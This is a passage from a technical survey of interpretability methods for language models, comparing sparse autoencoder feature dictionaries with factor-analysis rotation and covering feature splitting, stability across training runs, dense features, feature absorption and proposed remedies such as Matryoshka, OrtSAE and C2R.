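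Some agreement would arise by chance, because a large dictionary has a feature fairly close to almost any direction. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about .15 with the nearest of 30,000 other random directions. The median GPT-2 component is much closer to its match than that, while the component with the weakest match is no closer than chance. But a cosine of .44 means that the matching feature accounts for only about a fifth of the component's squared length (.44² = .19), so the two are related but not the same.

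Liu and Han then checked whether the closest feature was active on the token where the component scored highest. It was active for all six median and highest matches across the three models, and inactive for the three lowest. Components and features also differed in how their activity spread over a sentence. In a sentence about depositing a check, a GPT-2 component for finance stayed active over "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", whereas most of the autoencoder features peaked at one word or a short span.

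Such disagreement does not show which method is right. A broad financial component might be a real factor that the autoencoder split, or a blend of several real factors that ICA had too few components to separate. The comparison still helped check labels. The closest match to a component labelled "female-centered narrative" was a feature that a public website described as "positive affirmations and encouragement". This feature responded more strongly to a sentence about a woman's interests (99.5) than to the same sentence about a man (77.0), which the public label does not explain.

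### Axes that recur in other networks

Thurstone hoped that a properly rotated factor would reappear in other studies, and researchers can test for the same kind of recurrence directly in neural networks. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on individual neurons, which are the axes a network has without any rotation. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models and used a small one, Pythia-160M, as the reference. They matched each neuron in one model with the most strongly correlated neuron in the other, then measured the correlation between the matched neurons on new sentences. They then randomly rotated one model's axes, which preserves every distance between sentences, and repeated the matching.

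The average correlation was .27 with the original neurons and .25 after a random rotation. The drop was small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Matching neurons with human brain activity gave a similar result. The correlation with fMRI recordings of people reading the same sentences fell from .065 to .054 in one experiment and from .071 to .052 in another. In both experiments, the correlation was lower after rotation for all 12 models.

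The neurons' own axes are therefore not arbitrary, although Anderson and Rubin's objection suggests they would be if the activations were Gaussian. De Varda and colleagues also trained a rotation to maximise the match, and it scored higher than the original neurons in essentially every comparison. They trained a new rotation for each comparison, so its score is an upper limit and does not show that one set of axes would suit every target. Most of the correlation also remains after a random rotation, so on this measure the choice of axes matters much less than the space they span.

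### More concepts than axes

Rotation cannot produce more axes than the activations have dimensions, and whitened activations from GPT-2 Small have at most 768. If the superposition hypothesis is right and the model stores many more concepts than that, ICA must leave most of them out or blend them. In the example of three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, ICA returns two perpendicular axes, which can line up with only one of the three directions. Liu and Han suggest trying versions of ICA that allow more components than dimensions. These versions lack the fixed set of perpendicular axes that the varimax proof depends on, and identifying a dictionary with more features than dimensions requires other conditions.

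The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Suppose 10% of tokens concern animals and 2% concern dogs, with the dog tokens counted in both groups. The two concepts then correlate at .43, but ICA requires every pair of components to be uncorrelated, so it cannot have one component for each. "Dogs" and "animals other than dogs" correlate at only −.04. A method that looks for independent components will therefore find something close to that pair, and a researcher who wanted a component for animals in general will get one that leaves out dogs.

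Relaxing independence a little can do considerable harm. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) rotates loadings based on word embeddings with varimax and includes a simulation with two planted directions. One predicts the outcome, and the other is not perpendicular to it. After rotation, the second axis matched its planted direction hardly better than a random axis would, but it still helped to predict the outcome on new data. An axis can therefore do well in a test of prediction, such as sparse probing, without corresponding to any of the factors that generated the data.

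## Feature dictionaries retrained at different sizes on the same network

Unlike a rotation, a sparse autoencoder can have any number of features, so researchers must choose how many to train. They can then check whether the same features reappear in another training run or at another size, as Thurstone hoped his factors would in other studies. This check is much easier with a network because researchers can retrain the autoencoder on the same activations as often as their budget allows.

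### Judging whether a feature has one meaning

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, took their 512 neurons from a very small language model with one attention layer followed by one layer of neurons. They trained their dictionaries on 8 billion of the model's activations.

"Towards Monosemanticity" relies more on human judgement than on any metric. One author scored features and neurons without knowing which was which, based on how well an explanation fitted the examples, how specific it was, and whether it also fitted the next tokens that the feature made more likely. The examples came from eleven equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation, because many neurons seem to have one meaning in their strongest examples and others in weaker ones. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Across 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12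 for features and 0 for neurons.

To cover more features, "Towards Monosemanticity" had the language model Claude write an explanation of each one and then use it to predict the feature's activity on new text. Claude's predictions were much better for features than for neurons. It also guessed which next tokens a feature favors with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for chance.

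Even the best features sometimes respond to unrelated tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature is active. The share is 98% where the feature is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active. In a features-by-concepts table, this feature would have one salient loading and some small secondary ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction at a slight angle to the correct one could produce such weak, off-topic responses.

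### One base64 feature becomes several

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for it, the 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. Of the three features in the second dictionary, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third responded to strings that encoded ordinary text, a pattern Bricken and colleagues recognized only after decoding them.

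Distinguishing letters from digits helps the model predict the next token. Its tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token in base64 is never followed by another digit. The digit feature therefore lowers the probability that the next token is a digit.

Bricken and colleagues use the term feature splitting for the replacement of one broad feature by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. They conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary represents each cluster with one broad feature. If so, the choice of size matters little, because a small dictionary summarizes a large one. In their own comparisons, however, features merged as well as split when the dictionary grew.

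### Agreement between training runs

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model from a different random start and trained a separate dictionary on it. The typical feature in the first dictionary had a correlation of .72 with its closest match in the second, compared with .46 for neurons. The feature correlation reflects differences between the two networks as well as differences between the two dictionaries.

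In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested the effect of the random initial weights alone. They trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only those weights. An algorithm then paired the features one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and by decoder directions gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least .7. Of the 32,768 features, 42% met this standard. In a dictionary of 131,072 features for the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

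With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features still appeared in no other run. The overlap between runs was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. Many of the unshared features were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored .865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity to its matched feature in the other run was only about .10. A good label is therefore no evidence that a second run would find the feature. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the training loss. Browne met the same problem when rotation programs stopped at different solutions for Thurstone's box data.

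In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They matched features by decoder direction only, again requiring a cosine of at least .7. A typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The next table compares their main TopK setting (64 active features) with other autoencoder types, including JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero below a learned threshold.

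| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most stable type of dictionary fits worst. Even with ten times the usual training data, the unstable share in the main setting levelled off at about 8%.

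To explain why some features do not reappear across runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They found roughly the same plane in each run but different axes within it. A factor analyst would recognise this as rotational indeterminacy, here confined to one part of the dictionary. In GPT-2, the space spanned by one run's unstable features also fits the unstable features of other runs well. The same explanation is therefore plausible for many of them, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it covers all.

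The unstable features are also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often mention word fragments. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

A good fit does not determine which features an autoencoder learns, just as it does not determine the axes in factor analysis. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Those trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well, but in one common type only 29% of the features matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's standard. With 5 million tokens, 2% matched. Two runs on the full 500 million would probably not match perfectly either, so part of the gap may not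 be due to the amount of data.

### Agreement between dictionary sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues define a canonical set of features as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into simpler parts). They used eight GPT-2 dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, to test for completeness and atomicity.

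To test whether the smaller dictionary was complete, they inserted features from a larger one into it. An inserted feature that improves reconstruction adds something the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below .7 tended to improve reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Growing a dictionary therefore adds many new features as well as splitting existing ones.

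To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. It expressed each direction with about four of 2,304 broader units. The units for the Albert Einstein feature included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's units, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The units resemble Thurstone's second-order factors, but he analysed the correlations between factors rather than their directions. The units explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a feature is often only partly a combination of broader ones.

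Colored shapes illustrate the cause. A dictionary can represent three colors and three shapes with six features, two of them active for each picture. A larger dictionary can instead have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favors the nine, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

The main evidence that features recur across dictionary sizes comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match, at a cosine of .7, in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

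They also found that splitting can reverse. A broad feature that disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries came back in the largest ones. When they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features per text as the largest, the broad feature no longer disappeared at medium sizes, so this splitting came mostly from allowing too few active features.

Peng and colleagues support this with a uniqueness theorem. The theorem assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features, that small sets of feature directions are far from linearly dependent, and that the data contain every combination of K features with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary satisfying the same condition on directions can reproduce the data with fewer active features, and a dictionary with fewer features must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. This guarantee is stronger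 than any Thurstone had, but it requires strong assumptions. The colored shapes violate them because no picture has two colors and each feature is either on or off.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Peng and colleagues' persistence test included 4,096 directions, 3% as many as the largest dictionary has. They found that common features persist more often than rare ones, and Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that unstable features are rarer. A researcher can reasonably expect a common feature to survive retraining, but should check that a rare one does before relying on it.

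### Why nested concepts lose their own features

Splitting could come from the network or from the training loss. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the loss is enough to cause it. Dorrell uses the L1 loss from the first section, averaged over tokens and with 2λ in place of λ. The strengths can take whatever non-negative values minimise this loss, and no encoder has to compute them, so the results describe an ideal that real autoencoders only approximate.

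When the loss is at a minimum, no small change can lower it, and this restricts when two features may be off together. Suppose feature 2 is sometimes off, and let f₂ be its strength on a given token and m₂ its average strength. If θ is the angle between the two features' directions, then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of f₂/m₂ − 1 on the tokens where feature 1 is off. The same holds with the features swapped. With more than two features, the range becomes a convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points.

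For example, suppose feature 2 is on for 10% of tokens, always at strength 1. The value is then 9 when feature 2 is on and −1 when it is off. If both cases occur while feature 1 is off, the range is −1 to 9, which includes every possible value of −cos θ, so the pair passes at any angle. If the two features are never off together, the smallest value is above −1, which rules out nearly parallel directions.

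If feature 1 stands for dogs and feature 2 for labradors, the labrador feature is off whenever the dog feature is off, so the only value is −1 and cos θ must equal 1. The two directions would have to be identical, so separate features for dogs and labradors cannot coexist at a minimum of the objective.

The L1 penalty grows with the total strength of the active features, so it favors features that are never active together, even when this gives a feature more than one concept. If the "dog" and "labrador" directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1, a labrador token has a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 1.41. The dog feature can then stay off for labradors, a gap known as feature absorption. The new labrador feature has large loadings on both concepts, and no feature covers dogs in general.

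Peng and colleagues' theory, by contrast, allows broad and narrow features to coexist in a large enough dictionary. Their loss limits the number of active features but does not penalise their strength, so using two features for a labrador adds no penalty as long as the total stays within the limit.

Dorrell tested the condition on a public GPT-2 autoencoder and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, typically because one feature was active only when another was, so pairs do not pass automatically. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for the autoencoder to have reached the best solution.

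### The limit of a very wide dictionary

If two features with different directions are active on a token, they contribute f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ to the reconstruction. A single feature pointing along that sum can contribute the same vector with a strength of ‖f₁d₁ + f₂d₂‖, which is less than f₁ + f₂ by the triangle inequality. Adding this combined feature to a dictionary of unlimited size can therefore lower the loss. The same argument applies to every token with more than one active feature, so the dictionary ends up with at most one active feature per token, as Bach and colleagues proved.

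Dorrell works out how many features this requires. Tokens on the same ray from the offset b can share a feature, and tokens within a distance λ of b need none. When λ is close to zero, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. A new feature helps only if some token's reconstruction error e is longer than λ, because adding a feature along e at a small strength s lowers the squared error by about 2s‖e‖ and raises the penalty by 2λs.

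In this limit, each row of the tokens-by-features table has one nonzero entry, which is the strict form, except that the rows of tokens near b are empty. But the argument does not involve concepts, so a feature need not stand for only one. Suppose that tokens have ten independent properties with two possible values each, such as singular or plural, and that each value has its own perpendicular direction. Twenty features can describe such data with one concept per feature. The limiting dictionary instead has 1,024 features, one for every combination of values, so each row of its features-by-concepts table has ten nonzero entries instead of one. Its loss is still lower, because the total strength per token falls from 10 to √10, or about 3.16.

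Peng and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this result, because they assume that strengths vary too freely for any finite set of rays to cover the data. A training set is finite, so a wide enough dictionary can always cover it, but real dictionaries are far narrower than that. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for all their GPT-2 dictionaries, and the number of active features did not fall towards one as the dictionaries grew.

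| Features in dictionary | Active features per token (L0) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

New kinds of feature raised the number of features active on each token, while combined and more specific features lowered it by about as much. The limit shows the direction of the penalty's effect, but at these sizes a larger dictionary mostly improved the fit.

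### Dense features

Some features, called dense features, are active on a large share of tokens. They loosely resemble the general factor in intelligence research. A general factor has nonzero entries throughout its column of the loading table, while a dense feature has them in much of its column of the tokens-by-features table. Both describe something common to much of the data, and both fit poorly with a method designed to produce many zeros.

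In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these features were accidents of training, they removed the space the features span from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned far fewer dense features, which did not happen when they removed the space spanned by equally many ordinary features. The dense features therefore reflect something in the activations.

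Most of the densest features come in pairs with opposite directions. A feature's strength cannot be negative, so an axis that takes both signs needs two features, much as Liu and Han needed two labels for each independent component. Dorrell proves that two features are enough for data along a single line. The best offset is near the median, which leaves at most half of the tokens on either side. This fits the observation that dense features are active on no more than about half of tokens.

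Many dense features have a recognisable function. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, and others relate to parts of speech or to how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. One group is harder to fit into a table of features by concepts. In one text, a pair of these features separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one feature or the other, then used a second language model to classify which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. The result was "unclear" in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. These features may have no fixed meaning, though Sun and colleagues could not rule out a general one that is hard to put into words. If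 the meaning does change with the text, allowing secondary loadings would not make these features fit the table, because their main loadings would change too.

### Good labels for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label that predicts a feature's activity shows that the feature represents something the network learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled each feature, then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated it.

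In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped at every layer tested. The test was working, because scores fell almost to chance in a control that gave every token fresh random numbers as input. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones. This agrees with the one-layer study, in which Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights and could interpret few features other than those for single tokens.

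Features that respond to single tokens also explain much of the overlap in large models. A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time it appears, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word, and a label such as "the word 'nature'" is easy to write and confirm. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but not in those of random models.

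These scores therefore measure how easy a feature is to describe, and a detector for a single word can score well. Agreement between runs is a better test of whether a feature reflects the network's training. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the automatic labels could still score highly, but most of the stable features disappeared.

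## First-letter features in language models and the tokens they miss

A "dog" feature that stays off for labradors is hard to detect in a real dictionary, because nobody has a complete list of the tokens on which it should be active. With first letters, the right answer is known in advance, as it was with Thurstone's boxes, so a researcher can list the tokens on which a "starts with s" feature should be active and check which ones it misses. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first-letter spelling to discover and name feature absorption.

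### The spelling task

The prompts contain a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter the model must give. Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter on the whole activation. For each letter, they then found the feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's, and compared the feature with the probe on words they had held back from training.

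Most of the tests used Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

No dictionary's letter features did as well as the probes, and the kind of error depended on L0, the average number of active features per token. At low L0, a letter feature was usually right when it was active but missed many words. Letter features missed fewer words at higher L0 but were also active on words that start with other letters. The best compromise was an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

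### The word "short"

One dictionary for an early layer has a feature that looks like a detector for words starting with s. It is active on most such words but not on "short". Another feature in the same dictionary is active on "short", "SHORT" and other variants.

The direction of this second feature has a cosine of only .12 with the probe for s, about a fifth of the letter feature's. But it is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the letter direction to the activation. Chanin and colleagues set each feature to zero in turn and measured how far the model's preference for the right letter fell. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they took the letter direction out of that feature before zeroing it, so the model had been relying on that small component.

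On this token, a loading of .12, which few factor analysts would interpret, carries the first-letter information that the letter feature should have carried.

### Why the sparsity penalty favors a gap

The arithmetic is the same as for dogs and labradors. If "starts with s" and "short" have perpendicular directions and the token "short" contains both at strength 1, merging the two into one feature lowers the total strength from 2 to about 1.41.

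The next table adds the token "snake", which for simplicity contains only the letter direction. The last two rows give the cosine between each feature direction and each concept direction.

| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths on "snake" (letter feature, "short" feature) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Strengths on "short" (letter feature, "short" feature) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Letter feature's loadings (on "starts with s", on "short") | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
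| "Short" feature's loadings (on "starts with s", on "short") | 0, 1 | .71, .71 |

The first two rows come from the tokens-by-features table. Absorption puts them in the strict form, with exactly one active feature per token, but takes the last two rows out of it. Training has simplified the table on which the penalty is computed by complicating the one that researchers want to read. The letter feature now misses some tokens, and researchers can't see this from its direction.

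A partial merger also pays. If the "short" feature takes over a share δ of the letter direction, the letter feature's strength falls to 1 − δ and the total becomes

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²).

This is 2 when δ is 0, 1.62 when δ is 0.5 and 1.41 when δ is 1. It falls throughout this range, so under these assumptions increasing the secondary loading keeps lowering the penalty until absorption is complete.

The loading can be so small because words contain much more than their spelling. Suppose the letter has strength 1 in "short" and the rest of the word's content has strength 8. Separate features then need a total strength of 9, while a merged feature needs √65 = 8.06, which saves almost all the strength that a separate letter feature would use. The merged feature has a cosine of 1/8.06 = .12 with the letter direction, the same as the measured value.

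Chanin and colleagues' proof lets the merged direction grow longer than 1, so the total falls to 1 instead of 1.41. The conclusion is the same, and it agrees with Dorrell's result that nested features cannot coexist at a minimum of the L1 loss. TopK dictionaries have no penalty on strength, but Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *C2R* that a full merger frees one of the K places for something else. A partial merger does not, so the pressure to merge is closer to all or nothing than it is under an L1 penalty.

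Chanin and colleagues used a simulation to show how training can make a general feature stay off when a more specific concept is present. They built data from four perpendicular concepts and trained an autoencoder with four features on it. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the first feature's encoder acquired a negative weight on the second concept, which switched the feature off whenever both were present. The second feature's direction acquired a positive loading on the first concept, so the reconstruction still included both.

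These two secondary weights cancel exactly in the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. Whether secondary weights that cancel are harmless therefore depends on where they cancel. These weights also don't cancel in the way Beauducel's balance condition requires. If "short", "small" and "snake" each have a feature that absorbs the letter, all three have positive loadings on "starts with s", so the sum over the block cannot be zero.

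Absorption was only partial when the strength of the general concept varied. With both concepts at strength 1, the general feature was active at .22 instead of 1. When the general concept's strength fell to .75, the general feature was inactive. The merged feature contains the two concepts in a fixed ratio, so the general feature has to add the rest when the merged feature supplies too little of the general concept.

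Confusingly, *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for something close to the reverse, where one shared feature for fruit replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. If k of the specific concepts are active and each has content of its own of size α, the shared feature leaves a squared error of kα². With a penalty of λ per active feature, it costs λ + kα² in total, while separate features cost kλ. The two are equal at

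λ = α²k/(k − 1).

For three concepts with α = .5, the shared feature gives a lower loss once λ exceeds .375. A strong enough penalty can therefore eliminate the specific features. Even with a weak penalty, the loss is lower when the general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover.

### Counting the missed tokens

A missed token is not always a case of absorption. The letter L, for example, had two features in one dictionary, one for capitals and one for lower case. This is feature splitting, and it does little harm, because anyone who finds both features can still read the letter from them. Chanin and colleagues therefore used a procedure that allows for it:

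1. Collect the features that represent the letter, adding another only if it improves the classification by more than .03 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.
2. Find words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features is active.
3. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's answer on those words.
4. Count a case of absorption if the feature with the largest contribution points at least slightly along the probe (a cosine above .025) and leads the next feature by a clear margin.

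The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The procedure probably undercounts absorption, since it ignores weakly active letter features and cases where several features share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

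Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure for SAEBench so that it works at every layer and counts partial absorption. For each word, they compare how much the letter features and other features contribute to the letter direction. If the letter features contribute 3 units and other features contribute 1, the word gets a score of .25. However, they set no minimum contribution or cosine for the other features, so some of the score may come from the slight overlaps that any crowded dictionary has.

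With the revised measure, absorption again increased with dictionary size and decreased with L0. The Matryoshka type was the exception, as its score hardly worsened with size.

Jin and colleagues report more recent figures, computed with SAEBench's code on dictionaries with 65,536 features and an L0 of 100. Their baseline is BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs. The last column measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation, with 1 meaning no change.

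| Dictionary | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Absorption, Qwen3 8B | Preserved predictions, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | .191 | .147 | .007 | .9621 |
| Matryoshka | .036 | .035 | .003 | .9597 |
| OrtSAE | .082 | .098 | .003 | .9615 |
| C2R | .066 | .041 | .002 | .9628 |

Absorption is still common in ordinary dictionaries for Gemma and Llama, and doubling the training data for Gemma did not reduce it. On Qwen3 8B, even the baseline's absorption score is below .01, so the network or the layer matters at least as much as the type of dictionary.

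A dictionary can have a low absorption score and still lack a good letter feature. In a similar test, Zhang and colleagues found that the letter features in ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50 were active on only 9% to 70% of the words starting with their letter. No other feature had absorbed the missed words. Those dictionaries had no feature for the letter, so an absorption score alone would overstate their quality.

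The gaps matter most to anyone using a feature as a detector. If a feature seems to track deception or bias, its strongest examples don't show which cases it misses. Gaps also make interventions unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model would name by switching off one letter feature and switching on another. The change worked fully for some words and had no effect on others.

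### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka dictionaries, named after Russian nesting dolls, in 2025. Jin and colleagues' version has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as do the first 8,192, the first 16,384, the first 32,768 and the whole dictionary. Training minimizes the errors of all five groups together.

Suppose the feature for "starts with s" is in the smallest group and the one for "short" is in a later group. With separate features, the smallest group reconstructs the letter in "short" but not the rest, for a squared error of 1 in the equal-strength example. With absorption, the letter feature is off, so the smallest group reconstructs neither part and the error is 2. The full dictionary has no error either way. Because training also penalizes the smallest group's error, it favors keeping the letter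 feature active on "short". An ordinary dictionary has no such penalty. If both features are in the same group, the penalty no longer discourages absorption.

A token may then have both a general and a specific feature, so this makes the tokens-by-features table looser. The specific feature no longer needs a secondary loading on the general concept, so the features-by-concepts table can be stricter.

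The method reduced absorption on Gemma by about four fifths, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it led on five of their eight measures, especially at the usual levels of sparsity. In Jin and colleagues' table, it preserves the model's predictions slightly less well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *OrtSAE* that it takes about 50% more computation. They also report that it causes feature hedging, in which the small groups merge correlated concepts.

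### Penalties on similar directions

Korznikov and colleagues' remedy, OrtSAE, targets the merged direction. After absorption, the "short" feature in the equal-strength example has a cosine of .71 with the letter feature, whereas separate features have a cosine of zero. OrtSAE finds each feature's largest cosine with any other feature, squares it and adds the average of these squares to the training loss. To save computation, it compares features only within random blocks of 8,192, redrawn at each step.

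OrtSAE discourages any two features in the dictionary from sharing a direction. It cannot prevent all overlap, because these dictionaries have about 28 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. At an L0 of 70, absorption was 65% lower than in traditional dictionaries, and explained variance was slightly lower than BatchTopK's but about 2% higher than Matryoshka's. Jin and colleagues found a similar reduction in absorption, 57%, on the same network. They also found that 4.6% of OrtSAE's features were never active, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK.

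Much of the absorption may remain because the penalty squares the cosine between features, so it penalizes small overlaps very little, even though a small overlap is enough for absorption. A cosine of .71 contributes .50, but a cosine of .12, like the one between the real "short" feature and the probe, contributes only .014. The penalty also counts only each feature's nearest neighbor, which for "short" may well be the feature for another word instead of the letter feature.

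Pushing features apart also risks separating ones that ought to be similar. The network may represent two breeds of dog with overlapping directions, in which case a low cosine between them in the dictionary would be a distortion.

Jin and colleagues' method, C2R, also accounts for when features are active. In a batch of ten words starting with s, one of which is "short", separate features have a total strength of 10 + 1 = 11, and absorption lowers this to 9 + 1.41 = 10.41. C2R instead takes the square root of the sum of each feature's squared strengths in the batch, then adds these roots. Separate features now give √10 + √1 = 4.16 and absorption gives √9 + √2 = 4.41, so C2R favors separate features.

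The reversal happens only if the other s-words outnumber "short" in the batch. A more general version of this condition held for 88% of the absorption pairs that Jin and colleagues checked. C2R also multiplies the penalty by the squared cosine between the two features, so the penalty is zero when they are perpendicular.

C2R is stricter in the same sense as OrtSAE, but it most strongly constrains features that are often or strongly active. It had less absorption than OrtSAE on all three networks, without a clear loss of fidelity. Matryoshka had the lowest absorption on Gemma and Llama, so the choice between it and C2R depends on how much a small loss in reconstruction matters.

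### Masked training text

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, changed the data and kept the loss the same. They replaced a random 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the text through the language model, then trained Matryoshka dictionaries with 4,096 features on the resulting activations. They reason that concepts which usually occur together will do so less often in the altered text, so the autoencoder will be less likely to merge them.

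Their tables score absorption so that higher is better. Subtracting those scores from 100 gives the following percentages.

| L0 | Pythia 160M, normal text | Pythia 160M, masked text | Gemma 2 2B, normal text | Gemma 2 2B, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 160 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Masking helped most in the sparsest dictionaries, and on Gemma it made absorption slightly worse at the two higher values of L0. Many of the differences are only one or two percentage points and could partly reflect chance variation between training runs. At an L0 of 20, masking lowered the explained variance by about one point on Pythia and less than half a point on Gemma. Probes trained on the features did better on unfamiliar data, by 1.5% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma.

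It is not obvious why masking should help with spelling. Masking can separate "short" from the words around it, but not from its first letter, because "short" starts with s whenever it remains in the text. Masking may make the strengths of concepts vary more, which turned full absorption into partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' simulation. The score in these tables is for full absorption, which *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports separately from partial absorption, so some of the improvement could be a shift from full to partial absorption.

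### Matching pursuit

An ordinary encoder computes all the feature strengths in one step, which makes it harder to separate related features whose directions overlap. Suppose the directions for "short" and "small" have a cosine of .5. If a token's activation contains only "short", at strength 1, projecting it onto the two directions gives 1 for "short" and .5 for "small", although "small" is absent. The encoder has to learn weights or thresholds that remove this false reading.

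Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace this encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that works one feature at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Choose the feature whose direction best matches the residual.
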